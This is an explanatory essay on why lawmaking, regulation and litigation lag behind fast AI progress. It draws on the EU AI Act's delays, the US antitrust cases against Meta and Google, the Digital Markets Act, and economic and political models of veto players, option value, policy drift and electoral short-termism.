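How much can AI models change while an agency writes a single rule? Suppose the rule takes four years, or 48 months, which is close to GAO's average. METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, has doubled every six to seven months since 2019 and about every four months since 2023. Using seven months and four months:

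48 ÷ 7 ≈ 7 doublings, so tasks become about 2^(48/7) ≈ 116 times as long

48 ÷ 4 = 12 doublings, so tasks become 2^12 = 4,096 times as long

If models can do one-hour tasks when the agency starts work, by the time the final rule comes out they will handle tasks of about three working weeks at the slower rate, or about two working years at the faster rate. Nobody knows whether either trend will hold for four more years, but the product that officials studied for their first draft will probably have been replaced long before then.

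Only the length of the tasks doubles here, not the harm. A model that can work on a programming problem for two weeks isn't twice as dangerous as one that can work for one week, and a model can give terrible medical advice without doing any long tasks. Other harms may have a threshold. If breaking into a power company's network takes a long series of steps, most doublings change little, but the one that lets a model finish them all matters a great deal. Harm also depends on who can use the model, which safeguards its developer adds and how well the targets defend themselves.

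Some rules also stay useful longer than others. A duty to report serious accidents works just as well after twelve doublings, while a list of approved safety tests could be useless after two.

### The EU AI Act, from proposal to postponement

Passing a whole law can take even longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act more than five years ago, and the Act's main duties have not yet taken effect.

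| Date | Event | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 21, 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act | 0 |
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| December 6, 2022 | The member states agree their position | 20 |
| June 14, 2023 | The European Parliament agrees its position | 26 |
| December 9, 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal | 32 |
| August 1, 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
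| February 2, 2025 | The first bans apply | 45 |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| November 19, 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus | 55 |
| July 27, 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force | 63 |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 79 |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI inside products apply | 87 |

The EU was only partly unprepared for ChatGPT. The original proposal had nothing on general-purpose AI, but the member states' governments were adding it to their drafts before ChatGPT existed, and they agreed their position six days after its release. Their text was vague, though, and left the Commission to work out later how the duties would apply.

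Parliament went further in June 2023 and wrote direct duties for the developers of large models. In November, France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. France and Germany had promising AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and didn't want to hold them back. The negotiators agreed on a compromise in December, after three days of talks. It requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the largest models to also assess and reduce serious risks.

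The original proposal was mainly about high-risk AI, such as software that sorts job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Companies were supposed to use technical standards to show that they complied, but the European standards bodies were behind schedule in producing them. In November 2025 the Commission therefore proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law.

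The Commission first wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready. Parliament and the governments preferred fixed dates, which Leaseurope (2026), a trade association for leasing companies, lists as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI inside products. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide to the changes, calculates that this delays the duties by 16 and 12 months respectively. Duties already in force stayed in force.

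The delay took effect only six days before the old deadline. The governments gave their final approval on June 29, according to the Spanish law firm Garrigues (2026). White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the Omnibus was signed on July 8 and took effect on July 27.

So the EU took about eight months to postpone duties that it had spent more than three years writing. Postponement was easier to agree on, because many companies wanted it and the alternative was to enforce duties without the standards that explained them. But the EU can also add a rule quickly. The same Omnibus bans AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent or produce child sexual abuse material, according to AKOS (2026), Slovenia's communications regulator. It set December 2, 2026 as the bans' starting date, about eleven months after a scandal in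 which users of X got its chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs.

The duties on general-purpose models weren't in the Commission's proposal but have applied since August 2025, while the high-risk duties that it did propose will start 28 months later. This is probably because the general-purpose duties fall on a small number of developers, who can follow a code of practice that experts drafted in under a year. The high-risk duties reach companies in many industries, and the standards for them go through a slow formal process. A legislature can add a rule late and still have it apply early if compliance doesn't depend on other delayed work.

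### When the market changes during a lawsuit

Court cases have an extra problem, because the judge has to rule on a market that may have changed since the complaint was filed. The two biggest recent American cases against technology companies each took about five years, and in both, a product that was barely mentioned in the complaint turned out to be crucial.

In December 2020 the FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, accusing it of buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 to eliminate competitors. The FTC had reviewed both purchases at the time and had not blocked either. Judge James Boasberg dismissed the first complaint in June 2021 because the FTC hadn't supported its estimate of Facebook's market share, then let an amended one proceed in January 2022. The trial began in April 2025. Boasberg ruled for Meta on November 18, 2025, almost five years after the FTC sued and more than thirteen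 years after the Instagram deal.

To win, the FTC had to define a market that Meta dominated. It chose "personal social networking," meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family, where Meta's main competitor was Snapchat. This market excluded TikTok, where people mostly watch videos by strangers. The FTC also had to prove that Meta still held a monopoly, whatever its position in 2012 or 2020, because it had sued under a law that covers only current or imminent violations.

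Boasberg's opinions in 2021 and 2022 didn't mention TikTok, but by the time of the trial, Meta's apps had become a lot like it. He found that Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at posts from friends. He also noted that people spent more time on Facebook and Instagram when TikTok briefly went dark in the United States in January 2025, and that they moved to TikTok and YouTube when Meta's apps went down in 2021. He therefore counted TikTok and YouTube as part of the market, which made Meta's share too small for a monopoly. He added that including TikTok alone would have been enough to defeat the FTC.

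A faster court might have ruled against Meta, but TikTok already had about 100 million American users when the FTC sued, and the longest delay was the eight years between the Instagram purchase and the lawsuit. The ruling leaves open whether people would have had better apps in those years if Instagram had stayed independent. But a court that broke up Meta in 2021 might have spent years on a problem that competition was already solving. The FTC appealed the ruling in January 2026.

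Generative AI arrived while the Google search case was in progress. The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020 over the money it paid Apple, Samsung and others to make Google their default search engine. Those payments came to $26.3 billion in 2021. ChatGPT came out before the 2023 trial, but no witness there described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. By the hearings on the remedy, in spring 2025, AI chatbots were a main subject. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that searches in Apple's Safari browser had just fallen for the first time, and he blamed AI.

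The Justice Department wanted Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser and stop paying for default placement. He refused both requests in September 2025, writing that the emergence of generative AI had changed the course of the case. With their money and technical skill, AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than almost any search company had been in decades. A ban on payments would also have hurt the companies that receive them, including the maker of the Firefox browser. Mehta wrote that he was being asked to predict the future, which he said judges are not especially good at.

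Mehta did forbid exclusive contracts and order Google to share some of its search data with competitors. AI made this part of the remedy broader, because the ban on exclusive contracts also covers Gemini, Google's chatbot, which didn't exist when the case began. Google therefore can't use the same kind of deal to win the chatbot market. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department appealed in February, seeking stronger remedies.

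The passage of time helped the defendant in both cases, but the new product mattered differently in each because the judges were deciding different questions. Boasberg had to decide whether Meta was a monopolist now, so a strong new competitor ended the case. Mehta had already found that Google broke the law and only had to choose a remedy for the years ahead.

### From Google Shopping to the Digital Markets Act

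European cases can be slower still. Google displayed its price-comparison service, Google Shopping, at the top of its search results, with pictures, while its algorithms pushed competing services down the page. Foundem, a small British competitor, complained to the European Commission in 2009. The Commission opened a formal investigation in November 2010 and spent years trying to negotiate a settlement. It brought charges in April 2015 and fined Google €2.42 billion in June 2017, the year after Foundem closed. Google lost its first appeal in 2021 and its last in September 2024, almost fourteen years after the investigation began.

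The Digital Markets Act is the EU's attempt to avoid cases like this. It sets rules in advance for "gatekeepers," very large companies that run services such as search engines, app stores and social networks. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own services above those of competitors. The Commission only has to show that a gatekeeper broke a rule. It doesn't have to define a market, prove a monopoly or show that anyone suffered harm, so a company can't win the way Meta did in Boasberg's court.

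The Commission proposed the Digital Markets Act in December 2020, and the first six gatekeepers had to comply from March 2024, 39 months later. Within three weeks, the Commission was investigating Apple, Meta and Google. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million for stopping app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. It fined Meta €200 million for making Facebook and Instagram users either pay or accept personalized ads. The Apple and Meta cases took 13 months from start to decision, compared with 79 months for the Google Shopping case.

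Google's search results offer the best comparison between ordinary competition law and the Digital Markets Act, because the Commission has accused Google of much the same thing under both. Under competition law, the Commission took 53 months from opening the Google Shopping investigation to bringing formal charges. Under the Digital Markets Act, it reached the equivalent stage in 12 months, in March 2025. That was much faster, but it came more than fifteen years after Foundem's complaint.

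Appeals can still use up some of the time saved. Apple and Meta both challenged their fines in the EU's General Court. But the courts can rule quickly. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, lost its challenge to its gatekeeper status in July 2024, eight months after filing it.

It's harder to tell whether markets have become more competitive. After Apple had to let iPhone users in the EU choose their browser from a list, Aloha, a small browser company, told Reuters that its EU users had increased by 250% in March 2024. But a small company can grow by a large percentage while taking few users from Apple. European iPhone users also had to wait until spring 2025 for Apple's new AI features, about five months after Americans got them, and Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act for the delay.

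Rules set in advance also depend on what legislators could foresee. The Digital Markets Act lists the types of service it covers. The EU settled that list in 2022, and it includes search engines and virtual assistants but doesn't name AI chatbots. In January 2026 the Commission began to spell out how Google must share its search data with competing search engines, and it had to decide whether chatbot makers should get the data too.

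## Why do governments need so much agreement before they act?

Many delays in making laws and regulations exist because several people or bodies have to agree first. A single official with full authority could ban a product in an afternoon, whether it was dangerous or harmless. Democracies accept some delay to protect against bad decisions. Delay does more harm when markets move faster, though the protection can also become more valuable.

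### The cost of consent

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the standard analysis in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They imagine someone choosing a voting rule without knowing which decisions will come up later. This person faces two kinds of cost. The first is external costs, the losses the person expects from other people's decisions. For example, if any resident could order street repairs at everyone's expense, residents would order too many. External costs fall as more people have to agree, and they vanish under unanimity, because anyone can then block a decision that would hurt them.

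Decision costs, the time and effort it takes to reach agreement, rise as more people have to agree, and they rise fastest near unanimity. If a proposal needs 60 votes out of 100, its supporters can turn down a voter who demands a large favor and go to someone else, but if it needs all 100, every voter can demand one. In a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock give the example of towns where 20% of nearby property owners can block an exception to the zoning rules. Getting consent from 80% of the neighbors is much easier than getting it from all of them.

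A small example shows how the two costs trade off. Let x be the share of people who must agree, a the size of the external costs and b the size of the decision costs:

total cost = a(1 − x) + bx²

Raising x, the share who must agree, lowers external costs at a rate of a and raises decision costs at a rate of 2bx. The total is lowest where the two rates are equal, at x = a/(2b). If a is more than 2b, unanimity is best. With a = 100 and b = 62.5, the best rule requires 80% to agree.

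If the market speeds up, each month of bargaining lets a harmful product reach more people. If that raises b to 80, the best share falls to 62.5%.

| Share who must agree | Total cost when b = 62.5 | Total cost when b = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65.6 | 70.0 |
| 62.5% | 61.9 | 68.8 |
| 80% | 60.0 | 71.2 |
| 100% | 62.5 | 80.0 |

Keeping the old 80% rule in the faster market costs only about 3.5% more than switching to the new best rule. The bigger change is that acting together now costs more under every rule. Buchanan and Tullock compare this cost with the cost of leaving people to their own choices. If an unregulated market costs each person 65, government action was worthwhile when it cost 60, but it isn't now that it costs 68.8.

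A faster market could also raise a, because a bad rule does more damage when it applies to a product that everyone uses. If a rises to 128 while b rises to 80, the best share goes back to 80%. So a faster market isn't enough reason for governments to require less agreement. It depends on whether slow decisions or bad decisions have become more dangerous.

How much agreement is best also depends on the decision. Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about a simple majority, and they expected people to want more agreement for decisions that could take away someone's property. By the same logic, a government might need less agreement to recall a faulty product than to shut down an industry.

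The model assumes that people don't know which side of future decisions they will be on, but an AI company knows that AI rules will apply to it. Buchanan and Tullock say that the model has little relevance where one group expects to remain dominant. The model also leaves out people with no vote, such as foreigners and future generations, and doesn't cover whether a rule keeps working over time.

Requiring unanimity in government fully protects people only if private decisions also need everyone's consent. In their chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock accept that harm persists when people fail to act together to remove it. A company doesn't need its neighbors' consent to release an AI model, so requiring broad agreement to pass laws protects people from their government but not from the company.

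### Why each veto player narrows the choice

Real governments usually need the consent of particular people and bodies, rather than a fixed share of the population. The political scientist George Tsebelis named these people and bodies veto players in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995). In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president must normally all agree to a new law. In a coalition government, each party usually has a veto.

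Suppose we rate AI laws from 0 (no duties) to 100 (very strict), and the current law is at 20. Each veto player has a favorite point and prefers laws closer to it. A player whose favorite is 50 will accept anything from 20 to 80, because those laws are all at least as close to 50 as the current law is. The table adds one player at a time.

| Player added | Favorite | Range this player accepts | Range everyone accepts |
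|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 to 80 | 20 to 80 |
| B | 40 | 20 to 60 | 20 to 60 |
| C | 30 | 20 to 40 | 20 to 40 |
| D | 35 | 20 to 50 | 20 to 40 |
| E | 10 | 0 to 20 | only 20 |

Adding a player can never widen the range in the last column, because a new player can only rule options out. D makes no difference, because D's favorite lies between those of players who already have a veto. E wants a weaker law than the current one, so E blocks every change the others would accept. The distance between the players' favorites can therefore matter more than the number of players.

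The result also depends on who writes the proposal. If only A, B and C have vetoes and A can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, A will propose 40, the strictest law C will accept. If C makes the offer, the result is 30.

The evidence broadly supports the idea that governments pass fewer major laws when more players can block them. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), Tsebelis reports that governments with more veto players passed fewer significant laws in a study of European labor legislation. But David Mayhew found that the US Congress passed about as many important laws when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency as when one party controlled both. Tsebelis attributes this to the filibuster, which means that most major bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. The majority party rarely has 60 seats, so it needs votes from the other side even when it also holds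 the House and the presidency.

Health care reform fits this explanation. President Bill Clinton's plan failed in 1994 although his party controlled both houses of Congress. In December 2009 the Democrats briefly had exactly 60 votes in the Senate, and they passed the Affordable Care Act there without any Republican votes. Two bills are too few to prove the explanation, and Clinton's plan had other problems, including committees that rewrote it in contradictory ways.

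Tsebelis doesn't treat stability as good or bad in itself. You should want many veto players if you like the current law and few if you don't. When legislators can't agree, judges and officials often make the policy instead, according to the description of his research in the Russell Sage Foundation's *George Tsebelis*. This may help explain why judges made some of the biggest recent American decisions about technology markets.

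### The joint-decision trap

A rule that needs wide agreement to pass may also need wide agreement to repeal. In *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf used this to explain why the European Community, the EU's predecessor, kept policies that hardly anyone defended.

Suppose several governments must all consent to adopt or change a common policy. If they fail to agree at the start, each stays free to do what it likes. Once they have a common policy, it continues unless they all agree to change it. A single government that still benefits from the policy can then keep it in force for all the others, however outdated it is.

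Scharpf's main example is farming. France wanted to sell its crops across the Community, while Germany wanted to protect the high prices its farmers received. They compromised on an open market with prices near the German level, and the Community promised to buy whatever farmers couldn't sell at those prices. Farmers produced far more than people would buy, and the cost rose from about 6 billion ECU (the euro's forerunner) in 1976 to 16.5 billion in 1984. Governments made serious changes only in 1984, when the Community was running out of money and needed every member's consent to raise more. Even then, Germany compensated its farmers for their losses with its own subsidies.

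The trap is worse when governments have also given up the right to act alone, because they can then be stuck with neither a good common policy nor policies of their own.

The EU has partly reduced its need for agreement. The Single European Act of 1987 let governments pass many laws by a large majority instead of unanimously, and Tsebelis credits it with hundreds of new laws and a completed single market within five years. Most EU technology law now needs a majority in the European Parliament and the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

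EU tax laws still need the agreement of every member government. In March 2018 the European Commission proposed a 3% tax on some revenues of large digital companies. Ireland, Sweden and Denmark were among the opponents, and a year later the governments gave up on the proposal. France was able to pass its own tax in July 2019 because it had kept the right to tax these companies.

Member states have less freedom to set their own rules on AI, because the AI Act sets common rules for the whole EU. Changing the Act requires a proposal from the Commission, a large majority of governments and the consent of Parliament. The EU agreed quickly to postpone the high-risk duties because they would otherwise have started before the standards were ready. Governments don't usually face such a deadline for changing a bad rule that is already in force.

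### The case for going slowly

Slow procedures protect people from being outvoted. They also give people a real chance to influence a decision, which makes them more likely to accept it even if they dislike it. A law that had to win over some of its opponents is more likely to survive the next election, so companies can plan around it.

A slow process also gives officials time to hear from people they might not have thought of. A ban on medical advice from AI could protect a patient who lives near a good hospital and harm one who lives four hours from the nearest doctor. Legislators who finish a bill in two weeks may hear only about the first patient.

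Mistakes can also last a very long time. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, compare passing detailed AI laws now to "pouring wet cement during an earthquake" and argue that lawmakers are more likely to do damage by acting rashly on AI than by waiting too long. Once a statute passes, companies build their products and compliance departments around it, and some then have reasons to defend it.

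One example is a rule on flammable furniture that California introduced in 1975. It effectively became a national standard, and manufacturers met it with flame retardants that later turned out to be potentially toxic. California didn't replace the rule until 2013.

Dickinson and Frazier would mostly leave AI to the courts, which can apply existing law on defamation, negligence and defective products. A judge's mistake about a new technology affects fewer people than a legislature's, and later judges can correct it. Lawsuits also bring out facts that nobody knew when the product was launched.

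This argument holds up well for many ordinary harms. It is weaker when a harm is too spread out for anyone to sue over, or so large that a payment afterward is little use. Courts are also slow. Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge, writes in *Law at the speed of innovation* that courts are cautious by design, and warns that developers will keep releasing AI systems without clear rules while disputes move through a backlog. She suggests specialized tribunals as a possible answer.

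The furniture rule also supports both sides. California's mistake shows why a government should think carefully before it adopts a rule. But procedures that make it hard to pass a bad rule can make it just as hard to remove one, and California took 38 years to fix its mistake.

### When is waiting worth it?

The most precise argument for delay comes from economics. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) compares a government that hasn't yet regulated AI to an investor who holds an option, because it can act later if it learns that it should but doesn't have to. He points out that existing laws on consumer protection, discrimination and product recalls still apply in the meantime.

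Quasi-option value is economists' term for the value of the information gained by waiting. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest that a government could clear for farming. A government that waits can still decide to clear or keep the forest, but one that clears it now can't restore it after learning that a valuable plant grew there.

Regulation can work similarly. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new kind of AI companion app seriously harms teenagers, and that research will settle the question within a year. The government can order every maker to rebuild its app, at a total cost of $60 million that nobody can get back. If the apps are harmful, they will do $20 million of damage in the first year, while few teenagers use them, and $120 million in the second. The rule would stop all further damage as soon as it took effect.

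The table gives the benefit of each choice, in millions of dollars, compared with never regulating.

| Choice | If the apps are harmful | If they are harmless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate now | 140 − 60 = 80 | −60 | 10 |
| Wait a year, then regulate only if the apps are harmful | 120 − 60 = 60 | 0 | 30 |

Regulating now is better than never regulating, but waiting is better still. By waiting, the government puts up with a small amount of harm in the first year but avoids the risk of wasting $60 million.

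Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the exact rule for such cases. A government should act now only if the net benefit of acting now rather than never is greater than the value of learning plus the value of simply being able to act later. Here the net benefit is 10. Without new information, regulating in the second year would be worth nothing on average (half of 120, minus 60), so being able to act later has no value by itself, and the whole 30 is the value of learning. Since 10 is less than 30, the government should wait.

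Now suppose the harm is hard to reverse. By the second year, unofficial copies of the apps are everywhere, and a rule adopted then would prevent only $40 million of the $120 million in damage. Because the rule would still cost $60 million, a government that had waited would do nothing, even after learning that the apps were harmful. Waiting is therefore worth nothing, while regulating immediately is still worth $10 million, so the government should regulate immediately. Waiting would be better only if a late rule prevented more than $80 million of the second-year damage.

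The same reversal can happen for political reasons. In the first version, a late rule still works, but suppose the government has only some chance of passing it in time. Waiting is then worth 30 times that chance, so the government should act now if the chance is below one in three. This is a serious problem for Rinehart's argument, because the option to wait is worth little if the government can't pass the rule later. After a year, the makers will have more customers and more money for lobbying, as Collingridge's dilemma predicts, and a single veto player could be enough to stop the rule.

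Waiting also helps only if somebody learns something. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing when more information can't resolve the uncertainty. If companies keep their data private and nobody funds research, a government may know little more after a year. So the option argument is a good reason to delay an expensive, irreversible rule, but it also supports cheap measures that produce information, such as a duty to report serious accidents.

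Climate change combines the two problems. Money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, but warming gets worse while governments wait and may be irreversible. Nobody knows the exact probabilities for climate change or frontier AI, so the calculation can't be as neat as it is for the imaginary apps.

### What changes while nobody acts

Government inaction is often not neutral, because a policy can stay the same on paper while changes in society alter its effects. The political scientist Jacob Hacker calls this drift in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004).

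In 1974 Congress passed a law on workplace benefits with a clause that stopped states from regulating health plans that employers funded directly. Few people noticed the clause at the time, when insurers ran most plans and shared the cost of illness across many firms. Employers soon saw that they could escape state rules by funding their own plans, and they rushed to do so. To keep this exemption, they only had to stop Congress from changing the clause, which was much easier than passing a new law. As more employers switched, states found it harder to reduce the number of people without insurance.

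An American law from 1986 let investigators obtain emails without a warrant if the messages had been on a provider's server for more than 180 days. Storage was expensive then and people usually downloaded their mail, so an old message on a server seemed abandoned. Once people kept years of mail online, the law exposed much of their private lives. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that the Constitution requires a warrant. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to update the law, but the Senate did not pass the bill.

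Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, write that drift is more likely when parties are polarized, when there are more points at which someone can block a change, and when a law doesn't update automatically. The US federal minimum wage, for instance, isn't tied to inflation, and it stayed at $7.25 an hour from 2009 to 2024 while prices rose by more than 40%. Drift also suits people with unpopular aims, because voters are less likely to notice a blocked update than a repeal.

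Drift can be unintended, and it can broaden a law instead of weakening it. Dickinson and Frazier warn that AI laws which apply above a fixed amount of computing power will cover many more models than legislators intended. Drift also doesn't prove that a new law would be better, and Hacker cautions against assuming that policies should always adjust to new conditions. But a government that decides to wait should consider what effects its existing laws will have in the meantime.

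Drift can even benefit the player who blocks change. In the veto-player example, the law stood at 20, and E, whose favorite was 10, stopped the other four from making it stricter. Suppose new technology then weakens the law's effect from 20 to 5. That is too weak even for E, who will now accept anything up to 15. The five players can now pass a new law, but it can be no stricter than 15, even though four of them wanted one stricter than the original 20.

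## How do short time horizons hold governments back?

Even when every veto player would accept a safeguard, a government may delay it because the costs start now and most of the benefits come after today's officials have left office.

### Elections, budgets and brief tenures

Take a safeguard that costs 1 now and prevents a loss of 4 in twelve years. Economists give less weight to later benefits, partly because money invested today would grow in the meantime. At a discount rate of 3% a year, preventing the loss is worth

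4 ÷ 1.03^12 ≈ 2.8

today, nearly three times the cost. Now consider an official who has a 60% chance of surviving each election and who counts only benefits that arrive while he or she is in office. With three elections before the loss would occur, preventing it is worth

4 × 0.6^3 ≈ 0.86

to the official, which is less than the cost. Nothing here assumes that the official is impatient, but the risk of losing office has the same effect as a discount rate of about 14% a year.

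The result depends on when the loss would occur:

| Years until the loss | Elections before it | Value of preventing it at a 3% discount rate | Value to the official |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 2 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 3 | 2.8 | 0.9 |

The official would pay for the safeguard if the loss were four or eight years away. So fast markets could make short horizons less of a problem, at least for harms that arrive quickly. If an AI model causes a serious accident within two years of its release, the official who ignored the warnings will probably still be there to take the blame. But some preparations take much longer. A government that wants skilled inspectors and a good testing laboratory in five years has to start paying for them now, and a successor may get the credit.

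Budget rules can shorten the horizon further. The US Congressional Budget Office usually estimates the cost of a bill over ten years, so a safeguard whose benefits begin in year twelve appears only as a cost. *Governing for the Future* (Boston, 2014) quotes a 2010 report by two American advisory bodies, which found that the federal budget process gives too little weight to future generations.

Many officials also leave long before the next election. In November 2023 Britain appointed its sixteenth housing minister since 2010. A minister who expects to stay for about ten months has little reason to start a five-year project, and may barely have time to understand the one a predecessor started.

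### What voters reward

The best-known evidence on electoral short-termism comes from American disaster spending. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined election results, federal spending and disaster damage for nearly all of the 3,141 US counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. They compared each county with itself over time, so that a county that always floods or always votes Republican wouldn't distort the result, and they also removed the effect of national swings.

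Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief spending, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person over the three years before an election, the party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 spent.

Yet preparedness was the better investment. A 1% increase in preparedness spending reduced later damage by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion over the three years before each of the 1996, 2000 and 2004 elections, while the government had spent only about $670 million on preparedness over the previous two election cycles, so each extra dollar prevented

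0.105 × 47,000 ÷ 670 ≈ $7.37

of damage in a single cycle. Counting later cycles too, and allowing for interest and for levees wearing out, Healy and Malhotra put the total at about $15. These are rough figures. The standard error implies a 95% range of about $1.60 to $13 for the single-cycle estimate, and the next dollar would probably do less good than the average one, because governments tend to start with the most urgent projects.

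Voters rewarded disaster relief more than preparedness, and spending shifted accordingly. Between the 1988 and 2004 election cycles, relief spending rose from $5.00 to $68.18 a person, while spending on preparedness for natural disasters fell from $1.41 to $0.53. Protective projects can also be delayed for decades. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on New Orleans's levees and planned to finish in 1978. It moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005.

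Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic because they won't pay to prepare for disasters. But several of their results don't fit the idea that voters forget the past and ignore the future. Relief spending in the final year before an election had about the same effect on votes as relief spending over the previous three years. Voters also gave no credit for preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. They rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, perhaps because people notice a check more than a public service. Money for clearing debris won no votes, even though its benefits were immediate.

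### Are voters really short-sighted?

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) found in two large national US surveys that most people supported more spending on disaster prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief. Respondents also rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief. People may give these answers to look responsible, but actual ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other measures.

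This doesn't necessarily contradict the county results. Survey respondents learn what a candidate did about floods, but voters in a real election may never hear that a levee held. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes research that attributes opposition to preparedness to missing or mistaken information about its benefits, rather than to a lack of experience with disasters.

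Voters prefer benefits to come sooner. Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, asked 2,405 people in the UK to choose between hypothetical policies for saving lives. Among those aged 55 and over, a policy that paid off within 10 years was 19 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one that took 50. But the number of lives saved mattered more than the date, and people generally preferred a large benefit later to a small one soon. They also didn't especially favor policies that would pay off before their own deaths, which suggests that selfishness isn't the main reason for their impatience.

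Distrust may be a better explanation. Jacobs and Matthews (2013), in *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*, describe an experiment in which Americans considered paying more into Social Security, the public pension system, to avoid a funding crisis. Support was nearly 20% higher when the crisis was five years away than when it was forty years away. The delay mattered only to people with little trust in government, who doubted that politicians would keep the money for its purpose. (A similar experiment in Finland found that political trust made no such difference, so this may not hold everywhere.)

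Politicians seem to think worse of voters than the evidence justifies. King's College London's *Politicians hold pessimistic view of voters capabilities* summarizes a study of almost 1,000 politicians and 12,000 citizens in 11 democracies. Politicians consistently believed that voters care more about the short term than the long term, while citizens in nearly every country were less likely to think so. Politicians' beliefs about voters seem to affect policy. In *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023) repeatedly asked more than 1,500 elected politicians to choose between short-term and long-term benefits. Those who thought voters were short-sighted chose differently from those who didn't, but the researchers found no evidence that politicians' choices depended on how close the next election was.

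That last result counts against the simple model of an official in the 60% example, which predicts that the official's horizon will shrink as an election approaches. It also makes the problem look easier to fix, since correcting a politician's mistaken view of voters is easier than abolishing elections. But a politician who expects no votes for prevention could still be right if most voters never learn that it happened.

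### Promises that nobody believes

A government can fail to protect the future even when its officials are patient and well informed. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed this in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which states that the bad outcome "is not due to myopia." They called the problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan today includes a promise the government will later have good reason to break.

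"Rules Rather than Discretion" gives the example of a flood plain where nobody should build. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 families would each gain 1 from living there but expect to lose 3 to floods, and that a levee to stop the floods would cost 200. If the government convinced everyone that it would never build the levee, no family would move in, because each would lose 2 overall. But once 100 houses are standing, the levee would prevent losses of 300, so a sensible government builds it. The families foresee this and move in. They gain 100 in total, the government spends 200, and society ends up 100 worse off than if the land had stayed empty.

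The government did the best thing available at every step. It could have avoided the loss only by giving up the choice in advance, for example with an enforceable ban on building there.

Governments face many similar temptations with new technology. Suppose a government announces that in three years it will withdraw any AI system that lacks a certain safeguard. By then, hospitals and banks may depend on a system without it, and withdrawing that system could do more harm than leaving it in place. A developer who expects the government to give way has little reason to pay for the safeguard and good reason to sign up as many hospitals as possible. This is partly why Margan's "too big to ban" strategy works. The EU's late postponement of its high-risk AI duties may have been reasonable, because the technical standards weren't ready. But it rewarded companies that had waited, and some may wait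 longer before the next deadline.

Kydland and Prescott also applied the idea to inflation. In a simple version of their model, with percentages written as plain numbers,

unemployment = normal rate + 0.5 × (expected inflation − actual inflation).

Suppose the government wants to keep unemployment + 0.05 × inflation² as low as possible. Once people have formed their expectations, an extra point of inflation cuts unemployment by half a point. The government accepts more inflation until the harm from another point equals the benefit of lower unemployment, which happens at 5%. But people work this out and expect 5%, so unemployment stays at its normal rate despite the inflation. If the government could credibly promise zero inflation, unemployment would be the same and prices would be stable.

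### When governments do pay now for later gains

Some elected governments have imposed large costs on voters for benefits decades away. The political scientist Alan Jacobs studied pension reforms to find out why. As people live longer and have fewer children, pensions become harder to pay for. A government can raise money early or leave the problem to later workers and retirees.

In 1977 the US Congress passed what was then the country's largest peacetime tax increase to support Social Security, and in 1983 it added more tax increases and some immediate benefit cuts. Canada faced a rise in pension contributions from 5.6% of earnings to 14.2% by 2030, but in 1998 it agreed instead to raise them to 9.9% within about six years and invest the surplus. In Britain, by contrast, Margaret Thatcher's government in 1986 mostly cut the pensions of people who would retire much later.

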